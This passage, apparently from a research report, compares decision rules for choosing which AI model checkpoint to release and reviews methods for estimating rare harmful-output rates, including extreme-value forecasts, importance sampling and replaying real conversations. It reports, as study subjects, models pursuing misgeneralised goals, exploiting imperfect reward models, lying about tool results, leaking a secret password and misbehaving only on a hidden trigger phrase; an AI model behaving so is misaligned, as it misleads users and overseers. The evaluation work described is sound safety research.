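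One reply is that most additions leave the regret ranking unchanged. Puppe and Schlag show that the ranking can change only if the new option is the single best one in some scenario. Releasing nothing, with values of 0, 0 and 0, is not the best in any scenario, so adding it has no effect, and neither does adding an early checkpoint that later ones beat in every scenario. The lab can also restrict the list to models it would be willing to release, and fix that list before it sees the results. This would keep D out, but a serious candidate could still have the same effect as D.

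Savage replied that nobody should expect the rule to identify the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where the probabilities are too vague to use, and he thought it was reasonable only when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what other serious options risk. In the first table, the rule picks B, which is never more than 10 short of the best available result, while A can fall short by 60 and C by 50. With D on the list, even the smallest maximum regret is 70, so by Savage's standard there is no longer much reason to use the rule.

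He also pointed out that switching looks less absurd when a group is choosing. A banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. Anyone who insists on a ranking of options that never depends on which others are available, and who accepts Savage's other principles, will act as if they had assigned probabilities and were maximizing expected value.

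Savage's version also allows choosing at random. Among A, B and C, this makes no difference, because no mixture has a largest expected regret below B's 10. With D included, a random choice with a 59% chance of B and a 41% chance of D would cap expected regret at 47, below C's 70, though a lab probably wouldn't choose a release that way.

### When caution makes sense without probabilities

Maximin would pick C even if the chance of hostile use were one in a billion. It would give up 40 points in the most likely scenario to gain 10 in hostile use. It can also favour a useless model, or no model at all. If attackers became more skilled and every candidate's value in hostile use fell by 50, the three values would be −70, −20 and −10. Releasing nothing would then have the highest minimum, at 0. With the original probabilities, B would still be worth 82.25 on average, and minimax regret would still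 pick it.

Savage thought maximin was untenable because it can make evidence irrelevant. In his example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. His payoff is −1 if he replaces it, −10 if he uses it and it is defective, and 1 if he uses it and it is sound. Suppose a free test misses one defective ladder in 100. If the ladder is defective and he relies on the test, his average payoff is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is slightly worse than the −1 from replacing the ladder untested, so under maximin he replaces it whatever the test shows. Safety tests of AI models also miss some failures, and a lab that strictly followed maximin would get no use from them in a case like this.

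Minimax regret does use the test. If the test also rejects one sound ladder in 100, the largest expected regret from relying on it is 0.09, compared with 2 from throwing the ladder away regardless of the result. But minimax regret also ignores probabilities. Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, the chooser should toss a coin to decide whether to take it, although Savage expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment.

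The best defence of maximin is that some harm is irreversible. A common justification for expected value, that gains and losses average out over many decisions, fails if one loss is so bad that it prevents any further decisions. A lab that accepts a 1% chance of such a loss with each release has a 63% chance of suffering it within 100 releases.

Supporters of expected value can reply that the loss should include all the future benefits it would prevent, and that expected value is already very cautious if the lab sets the loss high enough. This is right, but the lab can hardly estimate either the probability or the size of the harm. In the first table, with hostile use at 5%, A has a higher expected value than B until A's value in that scenario drops from −20 to below −115, and a lab may have no good way to tell which of those two values is closer to the truth.

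The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defended maximin only when the probabilities are unreliable, the alternatives have outcomes that people could hardly accept, and gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little. The choice between B and C meets the first condition at most, because B's worst outcome is still better than releasing nothing and C gives up a lot of useful capability. The case for maximin would be much stronger if one of the candidates could contribute to a disaster and the safer one were nearly as useful.

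Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that it does not distinguish harm from missed benefit. It treats C's regret of 50 in ordinary use as nearly the same as A's regret of 60 in hostile use, even though C is still worth 50 more than releasing nothing and A's regret includes actual harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object for this reason to theories that measure an AI system only by how far it falls short of the best possible performance. They also reject measuring it against the worst possible performance, because that is what a malicious system would achieve, and they are concerned with systems that do damage while pursuing something else.

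They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system, so anything below it counts as harm. The orthogonal value is what people would get if events had nothing to do with human preferences, as in a random arrangement of the world, and it is usually far lower. A system is more catastrophic the further it moves outcomes from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people only slightly below the baseline. In the first table, A in hostile use is the only entry below the baseline. The definition does not replace a decision rule, but it distinguishes a disappointing release from a harmful one.

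### Scenarios that are hard for every model

When one scenario goes badly whichever candidate the lab picks, maximin compares the candidates almost entirely on that scenario, even if they barely differ there. This may well be true of candidates from a single pretraining run, since Chang and colleagues found that such models share most of their weak points.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, analysed this problem for models that will face data unlike their training data. Let *L*(*c*, *s*) be the average loss of model *c* in scenario *s*. The standard cautious method, distributionally robust optimisation, is maximin expressed in losses, and minimax regret optimisation subtracts the lowest loss that any available model achieves in each scenario:

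- Distributionally robust optimisation: choose *c* to minimise max*s* *L*(*c*, *s*)
- Minimax regret optimisation: choose *c* to minimise max*s* [*L*(*c*, *s*) − min*c′* *L*(*c′*, *s*)]

In their example, a model predicts a number, and its loss is the squared error. In one scenario the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so no prediction can have an average loss below 0.25. Two models are available: one predicts 0.3 and the other predicts 0.6.

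| Prediction | Loss when the number is always 0.1 | Loss when it is 0 or 1 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Both models have their highest loss in the unpredictable scenario. Choosing by worst-case loss therefore favours the 0.6 model, which is better by 0.03 there, and ignores that it is worse by 0.21 in the other scenario. Choosing by regret favours the 0.3 model, because regret subtracts the loss that neither model could have avoided.

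Savage describes a similar case, known to statisticians by the 1950s, in which a person watches a series of coin tosses, states the chance that the next toss will be heads, and is penalized by the square of the error. A fair coin is the hardest to predict, so under the worst-case rule the person answers 50% every time, even after 100 heads in a row. Under minimax regret, the person uses the earlier tosses to choose an answer, and the largest expected regret after 100 tosses is only about 0.002.

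Subtracting a scenario's difficulty from the loss does not always lead to a better choice, and Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 in one scenario, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in another. Minimax regret picks the second model, because its largest regret is 0.5 and the third model's is slightly larger. Minimizing worst-case loss picks the third, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice, since it avoids the loss of 0.9. The example also shows menu dependence without a contrived option like D. Both rules reject the first model, but if the lab leaves it out, minimax regret switches to the third.

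For a release decision, it matters whether the lab could have avoided the difficulty. Unlike the unpredictability of a fair coin, a model's harm is avoidable, because the lab can decline to release it. If every candidate would give an attacker serious help, regrets calculated by comparing only the candidates will be small and falsely reassuring. Including the option of releasing nothing fixes this, because the best value in that scenario is then 0 and each candidate's full harm counts as regret.

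Researchers working on image and text classifiers have often used the worst-case approach. They divide the data into groups, such as pictures of waterbirds taken on land, and judge a model by its accuracy on its worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to do well on this measure, with strong safeguards against memorising the training data. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one text task and two image tasks. On the text task, it rose by about 12 points, while average accuracy fell by about one point.

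Later work suggested that much of the benefit comes from how researchers choose between models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that careful ordinary training matched the specialised methods it tested for handling new kinds of data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who wrote it, argued that any such method is incomplete until it specifies how to select a model. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) found that information about the groups mattered most for selecting a model, and much less during training. This is encouraging for a lab that already has its checkpoints and can only choose among them. But these studies used small classifiers with a handful of known groups, and a lab can't list all the ways people will use a language model.

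Worst-group selection also shares maximin's weakness. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) considers a single disease classifier that serves several hospitals with different patients. If one hospital's data are very noisy, its losses can dominate the maximum, and training then largely ignores the other hospitals. Minimax regret avoids this, but it requires the best achievable loss at each hospital, which nobody knows in advance. The paper's method estimates it by training a separate model for each hospital alongside the shared one. A lab choosing between finished checkpoints can more simply use the best measured result in each scenario, though the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

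### Minimax regret as a training goal

Recent AI research on regret mostly uses it to train models. Some of this work deals with goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

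An average score can easily miss a model that pursues the wrong goal. If the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of the training mazes, and each maze is worth between 0 and 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that some model with the wrong goal will pass as good enough whenever the share of situations that would reveal that goal is no larger than the shortfall from the best average score allowed in training.

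The second theorem concerns minimax regret, where an opponent chooses the mazes to make the mouse's regret as large as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese away from the corner. A model that can see which maze it is in could, in principle, do as well as possible in all of them, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A model whose maximum regret is within some tolerance of zero is therefore within the same tolerance of the best possible result in any mixture of mazes.

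The experiments partly support this. In the cheese maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%. When the researchers gave the most advanced method the exact best score for each maze, it worked in all three test environments at every non-zero share they tried, down to one in 100,000. In practice, a lab would have to estimate those scores, and in a harder game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on estimates. The methods also work only if they find or create situations that reveal a wrong goal, and if the reward is correct in those situations.

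The guarantee does not carry over to choosing between finished checkpoints, because it relies on training to find a model that is nearly perfect in every scenario. A lab with a fixed list can only pick the least bad checkpoint, which still has a regret of 10 in the first table. No one seems to have published a test of minimax regret for choosing among checkpoints of a large language model. Maximin has no such guarantee even in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can also lead to the wrong goal when some situations have low scores for every model, the problem Agarwal and Zhang identified.

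The closest evidence for language models comes from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026). Because collecting human ratings is slow, labs train a reward model to predict them and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is imperfect, so optimising a language model hard against it can keep raising the reward while the answers get worse. Wang and colleagues considered every reward function within a fixed distance of the learned one, and compared training to maximise the worst-case value across that set with training to minimise the worst-case regret.

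For a single prompt, regret is greatest when all of the reward model's error falls on one response that it rates highly and the language model seldom gives. Training to limit this regret spreads the language model's probability over several of the top-rated responses. The spread is more even when training allows for a larger error. Training for worst-case value is more pessimistic because it can ignore the reward model's ranking altogether.

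The regret method reached a best held-out reward of 1.43, and the worst-case value method reached 0.79. GRPO and PPO, two standard methods that make no allowance for such errors, reached 1.27 and 1.20, so preparing for the worst-case value did worse than not preparing at all. These figures are the peak of each run, so a lab could match them only with a comparably trustworthy measure for choosing which checkpoint to keep.

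*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better result for worst-case training. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss so that the loss covers the worst feedback within a set distance of the feedback received. When the feedback was accurate, the resulting model did slightly worse than one with ordinary training. As the feedback became less accurate, the model's loss barely changed, and it began to do better than the ordinary model about 23% of the way from accurate feedback to the worst case allowed for. As with A and B, which model is better depends on how likely the bad conditions are.

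## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Any rule that gives weight to bad outcomes needs an estimate of how often each candidate fails badly, and a lab can rarely observe this directly. Suppose a model fails severely in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing no severe failures, since (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. Over ten million conversations after release, the same model would fail severely about ten times.

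### What a test with no failures shows

A test with no failures still puts a ceiling on the failure rate. If the rate is *p* and the *n* test conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small

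Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate in the example. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million conversations without a failure. Even a model that fails once in ten million conversations would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in that test.

Published results often omit the upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about one in 930.

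The rule also can't rank candidates, because two that get through 10,000 conversations without a failure have the same bound, even if one is a hundred times safer. The bound applies to a single candidate, so a lab that tests many and keeps those without failures needs a stricter bound.

### How many conversations a comparison takes

To rank two candidates by counting, the lab has to see both of them fail several times. If their failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations it needs for each is approximately

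*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of falsely detecting a difference between equally safe candidates. The 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With failure rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million conversations per candidate. The safer candidate would fail about 24 times and the other about 47 times. Telling one in a million from two in a million would take about 24 million conversations per candidate.

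Larger differences are easier to detect. Candidates A and B from the first section had failure rates of one in 100,000 and one in a million. The formula gives about 1.1 million conversations per candidate to detect that difference, although it is rough when one candidate fails only about once. Detecting the difference between their mean scores of 72 and 71 would take about 32,000 items per candidate if each item is marked right or wrong, and usually fewer if both candidates answer the same items.

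This is a good argument for choosing by average score. If a lab expects to see less than one severe failure per candidate, picking the candidate with the fewest is mostly picking at random. The lab may give up a measurable gain in mean score without getting a safer model.

Grading errors also make rare failures hard to estimate. If real failures occur in one conversation in 100,000, an automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will produce about ten false alarms for every real failure. People can check the flagged conversations, but not the millions that the grader passed.

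### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing. In a test with one response per prompt, a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries usually looks the same as one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this lost information to predict failures that have not yet occurred. Their starting point is the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given unwanted behaviour when the model is sampled. The forecast has five steps:

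1. Draw *m* test prompts from the same population as the prompts expected after release, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Turn each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, one in a thousand becomes −1.9, and one half becomes 0.4.
3. Rank the scores. About *i*/*m* of the prompts score at least as high as the *i*-th highest. Call this share *S*, and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to the ten highest scores. The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
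4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Turn that score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

In an invented example, the line has a slope of −6.64 and the worst prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of one in a million. Going to 100,000 prompts raises the worst prompt's score by 0.69, which halves −ln *p* and brings its forecast probability to one in a thousand. For ten million prompts the forecast is about 3%, so the lab would be warned of the risk without having seen any failures.

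The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is the Gumbel, the line is nearly straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores are of this type, partly by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls with more training, and partly because the line fits much of their data.

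They use the line to forecast three quantities:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts | max *p**i* |
| Behaviour frequency | the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a threshold *τ* | share with *p**i* > *τ* |
| Aggregate risk | the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of *n* prompts once | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p**n*) |

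Worst-query risk is the closest of these to maximin. Aggregate risk is more useful for calculating expected harm, and it can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts are

For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers calculated how likely each of four older Anthropic models was to give a particular harmful reply to each prompt. As a baseline, they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

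Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the worst-query settings, with test sets as small as 100 prompts, 72% were. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the forecasts are therefore fairly good, but some are useless, and Jones and colleagues don't provide error bars that would show which ones.

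The researchers mostly measured the probability of one exact reply because calculating it takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful information anywhere in each reply. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the worst prompt would get useful information more than half the time.

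The paper does not test whether the forecast can rank candidate checkpoints. In the closest experiment, the forecast was used to predict which of two query generators (models that write attack prompts) would produce the more effective attack for a fixed budget. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by more than two orders of magnitude. Checkpoints from one training run may well differ by less than that. However, a lab would test them on the same prompts, so some of the forecasting errors might cancel out.

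In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset labels toxic. The risk score was the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-case probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

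This was a hard test because only 44 prompts were used to fit the line. Also, an offensive first word is not a severe failure. With 5,000 prompts, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five scores tested. For a similar offensive-word score, it was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A lab therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

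Schwarzer and Niekum identify several sources of error. The line is fitted to only ten points, so chance can shift it. The true tail may also curve away from a straight line. The most troublesome source is a rare kind of prompt that happens to be missing from the test set. The scores of common prompts may carry no information about it, and a better forecasting formula would not help.

One proposal is to change the model instead, by fine-tuning it until its worst cases follow the line used for forecasting. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. But a more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. In an earlier version without a safeguard, training improved the forecast while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

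### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by sampling from a different source in which the event is common, then giving each result less weight to compensate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the candidate gives reply *x* to some prompt, and *q*(*x*) the probability that a deliberately less safe version gives it. The lab samples *k* replies from the unsafe version and calculates

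estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the replies that are failures

Suppose the candidate gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 1,000 samples, the unsafe version fails about 100 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in 100,000. Sampling the candidate 1,000 times would almost certainly produce no failures.

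Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) estimated how often five small open models would produce harmful outputs by sampling from unsafe versions of them. They made these versions by adjusting the models' internal activity as the models generated text. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

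Two models that score the same on an ordinary safety test can differ when sampled many times. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 direct samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but the researchers confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

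The method that comes closest to comparing checkpoints is ALE, by Reichherzer and colleagues. It takes two checkpoints of one model, before and after some safety training, and measures how the training changed the probability of each next word. It then pushes the model in the opposite direction:

ln *p**α* = ln *p*earlier + *α* × (ln *p*earlier − ln *p*later) − a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1

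Setting *α* to −1 gives the later checkpoint, 0 gives the earlier one, and values above 0 give models less safe than either. In the main example, the model completes code that compares two secret codes, and it fails if the time the comparison takes could reveal the secret. Two thousand samples from each checkpoint usually contain no failures, so they can't show whether the training helped. At *α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in *α*, and the slope can be calculated from the word probabilities of those 124 failures. Extending the line to *α* = 0 and −1 gives an estimated failure rate for each checkpoint.

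Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, which for some targets was only a few in 100,000. That is accurate enough to rank two checkpoints whose failure rates differ tenfold, even if one estimate is three times too high and the other three times too low, but not to distinguish one in 100,000 from two in 100,000. The evidence so far comes from one model with eight billion weights, writing short pieces of code. The method also works only if the difference between the checkpoints affects the failure in question, which may not be true when they differ only in their random seed.

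Importance sampling gives poor estimates when the unsafe version fails in different ways from the candidate, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the candidate sometimes gives a reply that the unsafe version almost never gives, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. If the reply does appear in the sample, it gets a very large weight, and the estimate may be far too high.

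Both happened in the ALE experiments. On one coding task, where the true rate was about 1.2 in 10,000, two versions of importance sampling gave estimates less than a sixtieth of that. On another, one version's estimate was 11 times too high. Extrapolating along the line came much closer in both cases, though for a slightly later checkpoint on the second task it gave only an eighth of the true rate. Importance sampling was usually more accurate when the unsafe version produced nearly all the candidate's kinds of failure, but a lab can check this only by counting the candidate's own failures, which is the work it was trying to avoid. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the candidate itself, without an unsafe version, and generating more continuations of partial replies that look likely to end in failure.

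The idea works for prompts as well as replies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for prompts that made very small models produce a particular word, then reweighted them. With about 65,000 model runs per estimate, this beat plain sampling for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. However, the prompts were strings of independently chosen words. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that get between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 questions wrong.

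Any search method has to find some failures. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase that the search can't guess, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton hope to avoid this problem by extrapolating from a model's internal activity, but their method was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests.

### Testing more where failures are likely

Stratified sampling is simpler and needs no access to the model's weights. The lab divides conversations into groups, called strata, and tests each group separately. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of real use and has failure rate *p*ₕ, the overall failure rate is the sum of *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ over all groups.

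The lab can then give the risky groups a much larger share of the tests than their share of use. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains the classic rule, Neyman allocation, which makes the number of tests in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of results within it. When each test either passes or fails, that standard deviation is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the failure rate in group *h*.

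Suppose a candidate checkpoint fails in one of every 1,000 conversations on risky topics, which make up 1% of all conversations, and in one of every ten million of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about one in 100,000. Neyman allocation puts half of the tests into the risky 1%, and the lab needs about 1/25 as many conversations as it would with random sampling to get the same precision. To tell this candidate from one that fails twice as often in both groups, the lab would need about 90,000 conversations per candidate instead of over two million.

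But this saving depends on already knowing that ordinary conversations are safe. The lab would test about 45,000 of them and almost certainly see no failures. By the rule of three, their failure rate could then be as high as 7 in 100,000, which is several times the overall rate the lab was trying to measure. If one in 100,000 ordinary conversations failed, they would cause about half of all failures, and the lab would still have a 64% chance of seeing none.

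*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. The allocation rule cut the share of human checks for one group of answers from 25 to 5 because the group's automatic scores were so close to certain, although the group still contributed a good deal of uncertainty.

Focusing testing on the questions that need it most brings a small benefit in ordinary accuracy tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to predict which questions those were. This reduced the mean squared error to 83.7% of its level under uniform sampling, compared with 91.4% when each group was tested in proportion to its size. Wrong answers on such tests are common and widely spread, so there is less to gain than when failures are concentrated in a few topics.

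The most precise estimate is also not always the best basis for a decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who checks results one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide on an update. Neyman allocation, which distributes checks to make the estimate as precise as possible, can give too few to the prompts that most delay the decision.

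### When users' prompts differ from the test

All of these methods estimate the failure rate for a particular population of prompts. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 after release is of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails in 10% of them. Those conversations alone add one failure per 100,000 conversations, or 100 over ten million. Three million test conversations without a failure would not have ruled out these failures, because the test included no conversations of that kind.

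Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same population, and they did not test what happens when the populations differ. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in their password game by fitting the forecast to the mildest kind of attack and checking it against stronger kinds. The average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so a typical error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

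They also prove that the prompts in the test and the prompts after release can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a difference in one prompt per billion barely affects those measures. If the lab knew that high-risk prompts would be at most ten times as common after release as in the test, it could allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. But it will seldom know that, because attackers look for prompts that work and share them, so a prompt that was one in a billion during testing can become common within days.

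Replaying past users' conversations makes the test more realistic, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method also becomes too coarse to measure failure rates once failures are rare enough.

A change in prompts affects the ranking of candidates less than it affects their estimated failure rates. If new prompts triple both candidates' failure rates, the safer one is still safer. The rates are fairly likely to rise together like this if the candidates come from a single pretraining run, because they share weak points. This is less likely if one candidate had extra training against the attacks in the test, because its lead might disappear when the attacks change. A lab deciding whether to release any candidate also needs the rate itself, since even the safest may fail too often.

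## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A lab that already has a public model can test a candidate checkpoint on conversations people had with that model. The lab replays the conversations with the candidate in the old model's place and counts how often the candidate fails. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, at OpenAI and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. The method can measure only failures common enough to appear in the replays, because it doesn't extrapolate to rarer ones as extreme-value forecasts do.

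### How a replay works

1. **Sample past conversations.** The lab picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. **Remove the old reply.** It deletes the old model's answer and everything after it.
3. **Generate the candidate's reply.** The candidate answers the message in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
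4. **Audit for new failures.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the lab isn't yet tracking.
5. **Fix the graders.** The lab adds any new kinds to its list, writes instructions for a grader model to detect each kind, and then leaves the instructions unchanged.
6. **Predict the rates.** The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 24 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
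7. **Compare after release.** The lab runs the same graders on real conversations with the released model.

The candidate writes only one reply in each conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the method may miss failures that build up over a long exchange with the candidate. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal a bad grader. If a grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

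### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, or harmful responses to vulnerable users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

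The researchers made three sets of forecasts from four deployments, because they used GPT-5 only to supply conversations for the first set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, so the final comparison was not fully blind.

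The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. These exclusions may matter more for severe failures than for ordinary ones, since someone planning serious harm has a reason to avoid leaving a chat history.

### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

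Knowing whether a failure rate will rise or fall is often enough to choose a model. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Both methods covered nine categories over three releases, or 27 cases.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
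|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

When rates changed a lot, the simulation was clearly better than the difficult prompts. It also got the direction right in 84% of the large changes across all 20 categories. Only four of the 13 large changes in the table come from the blinded GPT-5.4 study, but the simulation predicted all four correctly, while the difficult prompts predicted two.

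Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model failed on extremism in that test, so it predicted no change. The simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence, since its forecasts of about 1.3 failures per 100,000 replies amount to two or three cases in 200,000.

For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. A lab can't know in advance which categories will change a lot, so it can't assume that 12 in 13 of its predictions will be right. But getting the direction of a small change wrong usually matters less.

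In a later release, results on a difficult test again did not match ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August updates to that model, describes a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses about self-harm. The share of safe responses fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on the subject.

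### How close the predicted rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of category and release. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

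These are some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

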